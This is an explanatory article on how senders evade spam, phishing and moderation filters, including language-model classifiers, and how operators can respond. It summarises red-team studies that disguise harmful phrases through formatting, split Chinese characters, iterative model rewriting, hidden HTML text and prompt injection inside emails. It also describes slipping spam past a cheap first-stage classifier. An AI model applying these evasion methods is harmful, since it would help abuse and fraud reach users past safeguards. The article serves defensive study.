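Misspellings rarely hid harmful phrases from GPT-4o in one test, but the test doesn't show that they fool small models. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepWordBug's misspellings evaded GPT-4o 9.2% of the time and ShieldGemma-2B, a small moderation model from Google, 62.3% of the time. But each model's figure was almost the same under three different attacks, which suggests that many of the phrases would have passed unaltered. The larger ShieldGemma-9B missed 25% to 55% of the original phrases, depending on the category, and 38% of the misspelled ones.

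### Cost, and the cheaper classifier in front

*Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) measured the time and cost of judging a 1,000-byte message with seven models. Gemma 3 27B took 0.9 seconds and cost $0.000035, GPT-4.1 took 0.6 seconds and cost $0.00069, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 6.6 seconds and cost $0.0045. A service that handles ten million such messages a day would pay about $350 a day for Gemma, $6,900 for GPT-4.1 and $44,500 for Gemini.

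Small specialised models are much cheaper. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) estimated that open models making short automated decisions cost between $0.90 and $53 per million decisions. One of them took 71 milliseconds per request and cost $2 per million.

Including the policy in the prompt adds to the cost because the model has to process it with every message. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), testing one leading model cost $17.69 when the prompt gave labels and a rationale, and $62.65 when it also gave further details. But adding the rationale to a detailed prompt cut the cost of testing Gemini 3.5 from $48.48 to $40.68, because the model then did less reasoning. Operators should therefore measure a prompt's cost instead of estimating it from its length.

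*CoPE* (2025) describes a content-labelling model built on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The paper points out that a slow moderation model has to run after a post is public, and that platforms earn very little from each post.

For these reasons, a lighter classifier usually handles the easy messages first. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes this design for a video platform that receives hundreds of millions of uploads a day. A light model drops low-risk videos from review, and a large one examines the rest. Rspamd (2024) called it impractical to scan all email with a language model, and its GPT module skips obvious spam and ham. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, concludes that mid-sized models can handle most routine cases.

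This arrangement lets the sender bypass the language model. Suppose the invented filter delivers messages that score below 0, blocks those above 2, and sends the rest to a language model. "Cheap mortgage now Eugene Oregon" scores 0.5, so it goes to the language model, which will probably recognise the offer. If the sender adds one more word with a weight of −1.0, the score falls to −0.5 and the filter delivers the message without sending it to the language model. Operators should therefore send the language model a random sample of the mail that the first classifier would deliver.

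### Spam and phishing tests from 2025

When Tang and Li trained and tested their two models on the same collection of messages, the models classified between 97.9% and 99.7% of unaltered messages correctly. Adding good words to the start of an email still got all the spam past both models, perhaps only because of the 32-token limit.

Tang and Li expected complete sentences to work better than loose words, since these models take context into account. Adding complete sentences after the first sentence of an Enron email let 38% to 53% of spam through, compared with 27% to 38% for loose words. When the text was added at the end of the email, neither form worked consistently better. A second round of training improved accuracy on ordinary mail in most cases but did not reliably improve resistance to the attack.

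They also trained each model on one collection and tested it on another, which measures how well it handles unfamiliar mail. They call this a data poisoning attack, although nobody tampered with the training data. The table shows the results after two rounds of training.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-2: spam missed | GPT-2: ham blocked | BERT: spam missed | BERT: ham blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
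| Linguistics list | Enron | 32% | 11% | 19% | 40% |
| Enron | Linguistics list | 6% | 28% | 15% | 13% |
| Enron | Text messages | 2% | 71% | 0% | 80% |
| Text messages | Enron | 49% | 43% | 57% | 37% |

BERT, trained on Enron email, caught all the text-message spam, but only because it blocked most messages. The general language knowledge these two models started with did not make up for training on a different kind of message from the ones they had to filter.

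Larger models did well with no training on labelled mail. Hasan and colleagues tested them on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, and GPT-4o classified 95% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business English. GPT-4o missed 8 of the rewritten emails, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24 and Grok-3 missed none.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 wrongly flagged more legitimate emails after the emails were translated from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4's false positive rate rose from 2.4% in English to an average of 24.1% in the other three languages, and Grok-3's rose from 24.1% to 43.3%. Grok-3's perfect score on the rewritten phishing is less impressive given how much legitimate mail it also flags.

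### Words that stand out only to the reader

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues mixed the words of a short harmful phrase into a harmless customer review, then used visible formatting to make those words stand out. A reader can pick out the phrase, while a moderation model receives a mostly friendly review with a few odd words.

A group of 120 people compared 108 layouts, and another 250 read examples of the best 21. Readers recognised the phrase 92% of the time in the best layout. These readers knew they were looking for harmful content, so people scrolling through a website might notice it less often. In a separate check with harmless text, people reported harmful content only about 3% of the time.

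The table gives the range of detection rates across five categories of harm. The rates are based on one attempt per phrase, using the layout that readers recognised best.

| System | Original phrase | Mixed into a review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |

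Yang and colleagues report that after three attempts, detection fell below 1% across the 13 systems tested. Four older BERT-type classifiers still caught 12% to 16%, although they had caught only 60% to 69% of the original phrases. They may be more sensitive to individual words, which would help here but could also make them block more harmless reviews.

The comparison between people and models is not quite fair, because the readers saw the formatting and a text-only model can't. Testing people on the same words without formatting would have shown how much of the gap comes from this difference. Even without the formatting, mixing the words into a review got about 70% of the samples past Perspective, so dilution by friendly text explains much of the effect. In that respect, the attack resembles padding spam with good words.

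Yang and colleagues found that the effect of changing the prompt depended on the wording and didn't generalise well. They recommend building knowledge of such layouts into the model. If the model accepts images, an operator could also give it a picture of the post as readers see it, which would at least preserve the formatting.

### Chinese characters taken apart

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 980 Chinese texts, some harmful and some not. The researchers altered characters by either splitting them into their visible parts or replacing some of those parts with similar shapes from other scripts. Two annotators correctly identified 99% of the altered characters without any context.

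Each model judged the original and altered versions of every text it received, for a total of 176,916 comparisons. Of the decisions that were correct on the original text, 75.7% stayed correct after the alteration. The share of harmful texts missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

The models lost a quarter of their correct decisions, but overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. They had chosen the right one of four labels for only about half of the original texts, so the lost decisions lowered accuracy by about 12 points. They regained about 7 points by correctly labelling texts they had originally misjudged. Some labels therefore probably changed because the texts were borderline and the models' decisions on them were unstable. Two people labelling the same texts also often disagreed at first.

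The models differed widely. The next table shows the share of each model's correct decisions that stayed correct when the alterations covered the whole text, measured on a balanced subset of 157 texts.

| Model | Characters split into parts | Parts replaced with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
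| Average of 12 models | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Warning the models that the text might contain disguised characters raised GPT-5.5's result on look-alikes from 66.7% to 76.8%, but the averages across all models rose by only a few points. Giving the models a picture of the text improved results on look-alikes but worsened them on split characters. Operators who moderate Chinese text should test the exact model and input format they plan to use, since one company's leading model may do far worse than another's.

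### Rewording until the post passes

Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect result on split characters doesn't hold against an attacker who can change the wording and try again. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms, covering abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures users elsewhere. All had escaped moderation until users reported them.

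The researchers sorted the posts into 229 groups by content. For each group, a language model rewrote the posts using a shared strategy, such as sound-alikes or coded expressions. Another model judged each rewrite, and a third step checked against the original that the harmful meaning was still recognisable. The system then revised the strategy, for up to 12 rounds. The search by Sultana and colleagues is similar, but it looks for one successful rewrite, while this system looks for a strategy that works on many posts.

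| Moderating model | Original posts missed | Missed after 12 rounds, meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average of seven leading models | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Six versions of smaller models missed an average of 91.2% of the rewritten posts. Three of these had extra training on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, which helped one model slightly and the other two not at all. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise. GPT-5.5 missed 47% of the rewritten abuse but 98% of the rewritten gambling and fraud.

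These figures don't measure the share of all harmful posts that would get through, because every post in the test had already got past a real moderation system. For the same reason, even the original miss rates are high. The rewriting system also received the moderator's reasons for blocking a post, which real posters seldom get, and it kept the strategies that scored best on the same posts used for the final result. The moderators' prompts included a warning against blocking too much, and the benchmark doesn't measure false positives.

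The choice of rewriting model mattered just as much. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded on 73.0% of posts, Qwen3-32B on 39.9% and GPT-5.5 on 12.3%. GPT-5.5 did badly mainly because it refused most requests, returned warnings or wrote harmless versions. A tester whose rewriting model refuses to write attacks may therefore think the filter is much safer than it is.

When Jian and colleagues tested rewrites tuned against one leading model on another, 49% to 55% still passed with their meaning intact. Human reviewers also checked 272 rewrites that the automatic comparison had counted as successes and found that 228 still conveyed the harmful meaning. So did 128 of the 166 they checked that it had rejected as too garbled, so the automatic comparison probably undercounts successful attacks.

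### Hidden text and embedded instructions

Cisco Talos showed that hidden text can mislead a language model without changing the visible message. It gave GPT-4o mini the full HTML source of a phishing email posing as an Outlook password notice. The model classified the email's purpose as "Request Action", which matched what the recipient would see. After Talos added a small amount of invisible text, the classification changed to "Schedule Meeting". In a second example, hidden text changed the model's classification of the email's tone from "neutral" to "positive".

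The mistake was giving the model the raw HTML. In the source, a hidden sentence is ordinary text, and the style setting that hides it may be nearby or at the top of the file. To ignore that sentence, the model would have to work out how a mail program displays the page. Stripping hidden text with a program first, as described earlier, is more reliable and leaves fewer tokens to pay for. Rspamd sends its language model the displayed text, along with the subject, sender and links. Talos used one email and a small, now old model, and didn't test whether the changed answers would have altered a filter's final verdict. A newer model given raw HTML would still have the same unnecessary task.

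A message can also contain instructions addressed to the model, an attack called prompt injection. The model receives the operator's instructions and the sender's message as one stream of text, so it may follow the sender's instructions instead of the operator's. A word-count filter would only add the weights of those words to the message's score.

Hasan and colleagues added an instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. GPT-4o labelled 4.2% of them safe, Claude Sonnet 4 1.3% and Grok-3 12.3%, though some of these emails might have passed without the instruction. The researchers also added six kinds of instruction to polished phishing emails. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.9% of these, down from 12.7% without any instruction, and GPT-4o missed 1.1%, down from 4.2%. The instructions may have made the emails look more suspicious. However, these instructions were fixed and obvious. *Clouding the Mirror*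 (2026) tested a wider range of attacks hidden in phishing websites and found that even state-of-the-art models remained vulnerable.

Operators can limit the damage in several ways:

- They can remove text the recipient can't see, then enclose the rest in clear markers and tell the model to treat it only as data, as Wang and colleagues did in their prompts.
- They can accept only a fixed set of labels and send any other answer for review.
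- They can deny the model any power to open links, send mail or change settings.
- They can require other evidence before delivering a suspicious message, so that the language model alone can't release it.

None of these measures guarantees that the model will ignore the sender's instructions, but the last two limit what a successful injection can achieve.

### Where a language model is worth its cost

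Language models are most clearly better on messages that need interpretation, such as a misspelled threat or a new type of scam that the operator has no examples of. They are also useful when a policy changes often, because editing a prompt is faster than collecting labels and retraining. For large volumes of familiar spam, a trained classifier is about as accurate on ordinary mail and costs far less.

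A language model also can't judge facts that are missing from the message. Many phishing emails ask the recipient only to view meeting notes or review a proposal, and the theft happens on the linked page. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested ten such emails written to pass a carefully worded prompt. Only one model blocked any, and it caught three because their links were oddly built. The paper suggests adding information such as the age of the linked domain, threat reports and the organisation's list of known senders. A classifier that costs less to run can use the same information.

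These tests used models older than the best ones available in late 2026, and some results have probably aged more than others. Error rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on misspelled or polished text are a poor guide to current models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on split characters shows how much a newer model can improve. Problems caused by missing formatting, hidden text or unknown senders should persist, because a better model can't use information that the filter doesn't give it. The effect of repeated rewording is harder to predict, since senders can use newer models too.

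Many operators won't run the best model on every message. The cheaper model that filters most of their mail may be closer to the small models in these tests, so they should measure that model's weaknesses before relying on results from a larger one.

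## Running a filter while senders adapt

Some fraudulent emails contain almost nothing that even the best text classifier could judge. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that between April and June 2026, 87% to 92% of first messages in scams that impersonate a colleague or a boss were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" The scammer asks for money only after the recipient replies. To stop such a message, a filter needs evidence other than the wording, and senders have found ways around each kind.

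### Evidence that rewording doesn't change

Sender authentication checks whether a message comes from the domain it names. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and with DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature. DMARC requires the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails. Anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts must set up all three. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says Gmail has enforced these rules more strictly since November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

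These checks identify the sending domain but can't show whether its user is honest. On 1 June 2026, a scam reached more than 67,000 people in under three hours. In some emails, the scammers asked for a list of customers' unpaid bills. In others, they asked the payroll department to send an executive's salary to a new bank account. Microsoft found that the emails came from a Slovak domain and were sent through Amazon's bulk mail service. They passed SPF and DKIM and contained no malicious link or attachment.

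Organisations and users also let malicious mail through when they set up exceptions that override a filter's verdict. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* for July to September 2026 counted about 129 million malicious messages that forged the domains of business services such as DocuSign. Many had failed authentication and Microsoft had identified them as malicious, but they still reached inboxes because of such exceptions.

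Sending history is harder to fake. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen), an early account of Gmail's defences, describes a filter that counts how much spam and legitimate mail comes from each domain and network address, and immediately labels mail from the worst sources as spam. Google now tells bulk senders to keep user complaints below 0.1% of messages and never to reach 0.3%.

A spammer with a bad sending history can send through a mail provider with a good one. Taylor and colleagues saw spammers open thousands of free mail accounts, whose messages are authenticated and come from a reputable domain. The spammers outsourced the CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep automated programs from opening accounts, to human solvers. Senders can also buy tools and infrastructure for large-scale phishing. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) describes a Chinese-language marketplace that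 sold them.

Senders who rely on a shared service are vulnerable too, because the service can be disrupted. After Microsoft led an operation against the phishing service Tycoon2FA in March 2026, phishing linked to it fell to about 8% of its late-2025 volume by June. But total phishing rose again, from 2.4 billion emails in June to nearly 3 billion in September.

On a social platform, an account's age provides similar evidence. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) reports that fake accounts are younger on average than real ones because Facebook keeps finding and disabling them. Attackers therefore value hijacked accounts more, because these come with friends who trust the owner. To detect hijacking, Facebook's early classifiers looked for logins from unusual network addresses and places. Attackers responded by using proxies and networks of infected computers. Malware on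 the owner's machine evades the check completely because it uses the owner's address.

A filter can also look up a link's domain or open the page it leads to. To prevent this, senders put the link in a QR code, usually inside an attached PDF or Word file. Microsoft detected 18.7 million QR code attacks in March 2026 and 8.3 million in June. Other senders put a CAPTCHA in front of the phishing page, so a scanner may reach only the puzzle. Some send the reader through a redirect on a legitimate site. The June payroll scam asked for a reply instead of including a link.

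### Copies of the same message

Filters can also detect spam by recognising the same message sent to many people. The simplest method uses a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so a filter can quickly compare new mail with known spam. Spammers responded by adding different random text to each copy, which changes the hash. Steve Linford of the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus called this text a "hash buster" in a 2004 article on the Information Security News mailing list. Unlike good words, this text doesn't have to resemble legitimate mail.

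Near-duplicate detection looks for texts that are mostly the same. One common method lists every sequence of three consecutive words in each message and calculates:

similarity = sequences found in both messages / sequences found in either message

A 50-word pitch has 48 three-word sequences. If each copy ends with its own 10 random words, two copies share 48 of 68 distinct sequences, a similarity of 71%. With 50 random words in each copy, they share 48 of 148, and the similarity falls to 32%. The filter can then check how many of the pitch's sequences appear in each copy, since all 48 are still there. Removing hidden text first also helps, because senders can hide the random words.

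Senders can defeat this method by using a language model to rewrite every copy so that few sequences match. The filter then has to group messages by other features, such as the reply address or the layout of the email's source. Microsoft could tell from the email source in the June scam that a Python program had generated the messages.

That scam's 67,000 recipients worked at more than 42,000 organisations, an average of fewer than two at each. A company looking only at its own mail might therefore see nothing unusual, but a provider serving thousands of companies could see the whole campaign and notice the copies.

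Legitimate messages can also circulate in many copies. Newsletters and password notices are nearly identical by design, and Stein and colleagues report that chain letters forwarded by real users sometimes reached 1% to 5% of all communication on Facebook within minutes. It is therefore best to combine the number of copies with other evidence of abuse.

### Adding the scores together

The invented filter can weight a sender's history the way it weights a word. A sender with 80 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones gets ln(80/20), or +1.4. A mortgage broker who has sent 20 legitimate messages for every one marked as spam gets ln(1/20), or −3.0. Suppose a sudden burst of near-identical copies adds 2.0, and the filter holds any message whose total exceeds 1.0.

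| Message | Text | History | Copies | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded pitch from the bad source | 0.5 | +1.4 | 0 | 1.9 | held |
| Plain pitch from the broker | 2.5 | −3.0 | 0 | −0.5 | delivered |
| Plain pitch, sent in bulk from the broker's hijacked account | 2.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | 1.5 | held |
| Padded pitch, sent in bulk from the same hijacked account | 0.5 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 | delivered |

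"Eugene" and "Oregon" get the first message past the text classifier, but the sender's history keeps it out of the inbox. The last message needs both a hijacked account and good words to reach the inbox. An operator could stop it by capping the reduction for a good history at 1.0, which would raise the message's total to 1.5. The broker's genuine message would then also score 1.5, so the filter would hold it too.

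Adding the scores assumes they are independent, which is only partly true. Gmail's sender history depended on automatic verdicts as well as users' reports. A spammer whose padded messages pass the text classifier therefore also builds a better history, until enough recipients complain.

A second filter may add little if it relies on much the same evidence as the first. Microsoft (2026) found in its own benchmark that adding other companies' products to its Defender filter improved detection of malicious mail by an average of 0.13%. Microsoft has an interest in that result, so an operator should measure the gain on its own mail before paying for a second product.

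### Making tests expensive

A sender trying to find a message that gets past the filter needs to know the result of each test, so the operator should reveal as little as possible about those results. Taylor and colleagues give the example of sorting the spam folder by score, which would help users find legitimate messages that the filter had blocked, but would also help spammers who test whether their mail gets through. Including scores in message headers causes the same problem.

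A silent verdict hides from the sender that the filter acted. On Facebook, the user of a suspected phishing account could see the messages they had sent, but the intended victim could not. An attacker can check whether messages are getting through by sending them to a second account they control. If a mail provider suspects that an inbox is being used for this kind of test, it could deliver everything sent there, so that the sender learns nothing about what would reach other people.

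Delaying each verdict by an hour might slow the sender by only a few hours in total. Lowd and Meek's First-N search took 3,083 queries against naive Bayes, but they point out that a sender can test many words at the same time. Limiting how many messages each account can receive works better. If a new account can receive only 50 messages a day from unknown senders, the search needs 62 accounts to finish in a day, and opening that many at once may attract attention.

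The tests also resemble one another. Two 51-word messages that differ only in the last word have a similarity of 48/50, or 96%, so the program that finds bulk campaigns can also look for near-identical messages from new accounts. The sender could vary more of the text, but would then find it harder to tell which change affected the verdict.

Reversing some verdicts at random is a poor alternative. If the filter reverses 10% of its verdicts, a sender who repeats every test five times and takes the majority answer will get less than 1% of the answers wrong. The search takes five times as many queries, but the filter delivers a tenth of the spam it would have blocked and blocks a tenth of the legitimate mail it would have delivered. Lowd and Meek also considered adding noise only near the threshold, but objected that the sender could then infer from inconsistent answers that the threshold was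 close.

Silence also harms honest senders, who can't fix a problem they don't know about. Gmail's practice suggests a reasonable division between what to reveal and what to withhold. When it rejects a message for failing authentication, it returns an error code and the reason. This lets an honest sender correct the fault without showing a spammer which words to change.

### A routine for new evasions

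Stein and colleagues argue that a fast response can matter more than an accurate one. They would rather accept a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Facebook detected one phishing attack in its eighth hour. The June payroll scam had finished sending in less than three, so an operator also needs a way to remove messages after delivery. The rest of the response can follow six steps:

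1. Collect users' reports. Attackers file false ones, so Facebook took each reporter's reputation into account and limited how many reports a person could make.
2. Group the reported messages with similar ones that nobody reported. If users report only 100 of 1,000 copies, retraining without this step could treat the other 900 as legitimate. Taylor and colleagues warn of this problem whenever fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam.
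3. Add a temporary rule that blocks the group. It should target something expensive to replace, such as a network of sending addresses, and not a spelling. Test it on recent legitimate mail first.
4. Retrain the classifier on the whole group, after checking for messages meant to poison it.
5. Retest on saved examples of old attacks as well as the new one, at the same false positive rate, because a classifier can forget earlier evasions. Then search for new changes that get past it.
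6. Turn the rule off for a small share of mail. If the classifier catches the campaign without it, remove the rule.

An expiry date prevents the last step from being forgotten. According to Microsoft's *Manage allows and blocks in the Tenant Allow/Block List*, blocks on senders, files and links expire after 30 days by default, and administrators can extend this to 90 days or choose no expiry. Practical 365's *Combination of Azure Automation, SharePoint Online, and Exchange Online* describes the 90-day limit as useful because it forces administrators to review why each block exists.

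Exceptions that let mail through need the same review. Microsoft can remove an exception 45 days after its last use, and stops counting new uses once the filter has learned that the sender is safe. But exceptions for forged senders don't expire, and some may let through the kind of message that Microsoft counted in its 129 million.

### Altered spellings that aren't abuse

This routine needs changes for a moderation filter, because many people who disguise words aren't breaking any rule. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) define algospeak as deliberately altered language that its audience can still understand but automated moderation is less likely to detect. A common example is "seggs" for "sex". The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle uses algospeak, mainly symbols, in its TikTok posts. Its audience development manager explains in *Euphemisms and alternative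 spellings of sex and drugs* that videos about drug policy or extremism sometimes get flagged almost immediately.

According to *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a study of language on TikTok, creators most often alter words about contested subjects such as race, gender and sexuality. A rule against altered spellings would therefore most affect people who discuss these subjects. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) reports that people from marginalised groups expressed the most fear of suppression. It adds that no public statistics show how TikTok's moderation affects different communities, so most of the evidence comes from asking users.

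The largest of these studies, *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024), surveyed 627 TikTok users in the UK. About 13% reported that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14% believed it had suppressed a post by showing it to fewer people. Disabled users reported both more often, even among users who had posted on controversial topics. Black users reported suppression more often than white users (20% compared with 12.5%), but the two groups reported removal at similar rates. Bisexual users reported removal about twice as often as straight users (22% compared with 11.5%), seemingly because they were more likely to post on controversial topics.

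Some results don't fit the general pattern. Only 2 of 44 gay respondents reported a removal, and straight men reported more than expected. Some groups were very small, and users often infer suppression from low view counts, which can have other causes. The survey also can't show whether removed posts broke the rules. In an earlier survey by Haimson and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues cite, Black and transgender users described losing posts that had followed the rules, while conservatives had usually lost posts that broke them.

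Operators can correct an altered spelling and then judge the whole post, instead of penalising the spelling. Suppose 1,000 posts contain "seggs" and 50 of them are abusive. Blocking the word removes 950 acceptable posts. A classifier that reads it as "sex" and judges 90% of each kind correctly removes 95 acceptable posts and 45 abusive ones. But if the classifier already blocks too many posts that say "sex", correcting the spelling will make it block too many that say "seggs" as well. A rise in altered spellings among acceptable posts may therefore mean that the filter is too strict with the ordinary word.

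Code words can hide more from a language model than misspellings do. Fillies and colleagues altered 20 false claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o mini still flagged more than 80% of the claims when five words were misspelled, but only about 20% when four words were replaced with code words. When a claim contained a single code word, the model failed to work out the original word 60% of the time. The study tested only models, and people who share a code would probably understand it better. Moderators who know a community are therefore most useful for posts where ordinary words have taken on a second meaning.

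Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes. Suppose 60 authors appeal, out of the 95 whose acceptable posts were removed. If reviewers decide every case correctly, 35 acceptable posts stay down. Having people review all 140 flagged posts before removal would save those 35 too, but the abusive posts would stay up longer. Operators can add the overturned decisions to the training and test data. They should also review a random sample of removals that nobody appealed, because some users won't know how to appeal or think it worthwhile.

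Reviewers can be biased too. Ungless and colleagues cite leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed posts featuring disabled people. Having a second reviewer judge posts without seeing the first decision, and comparing error rates across topics and dialects, would help reveal this kind of bias.

Users can't appeal a silent verdict because they don't know that the platform has hidden their post. A platform should reserve silent verdicts for accounts with other signs of abuse, such as automated posting or a burst of near-identical messages. It should tell other users which post it restricted, which rule it applied and how to appeal, even though some abusive posters will learn from this that they need a new spelling.
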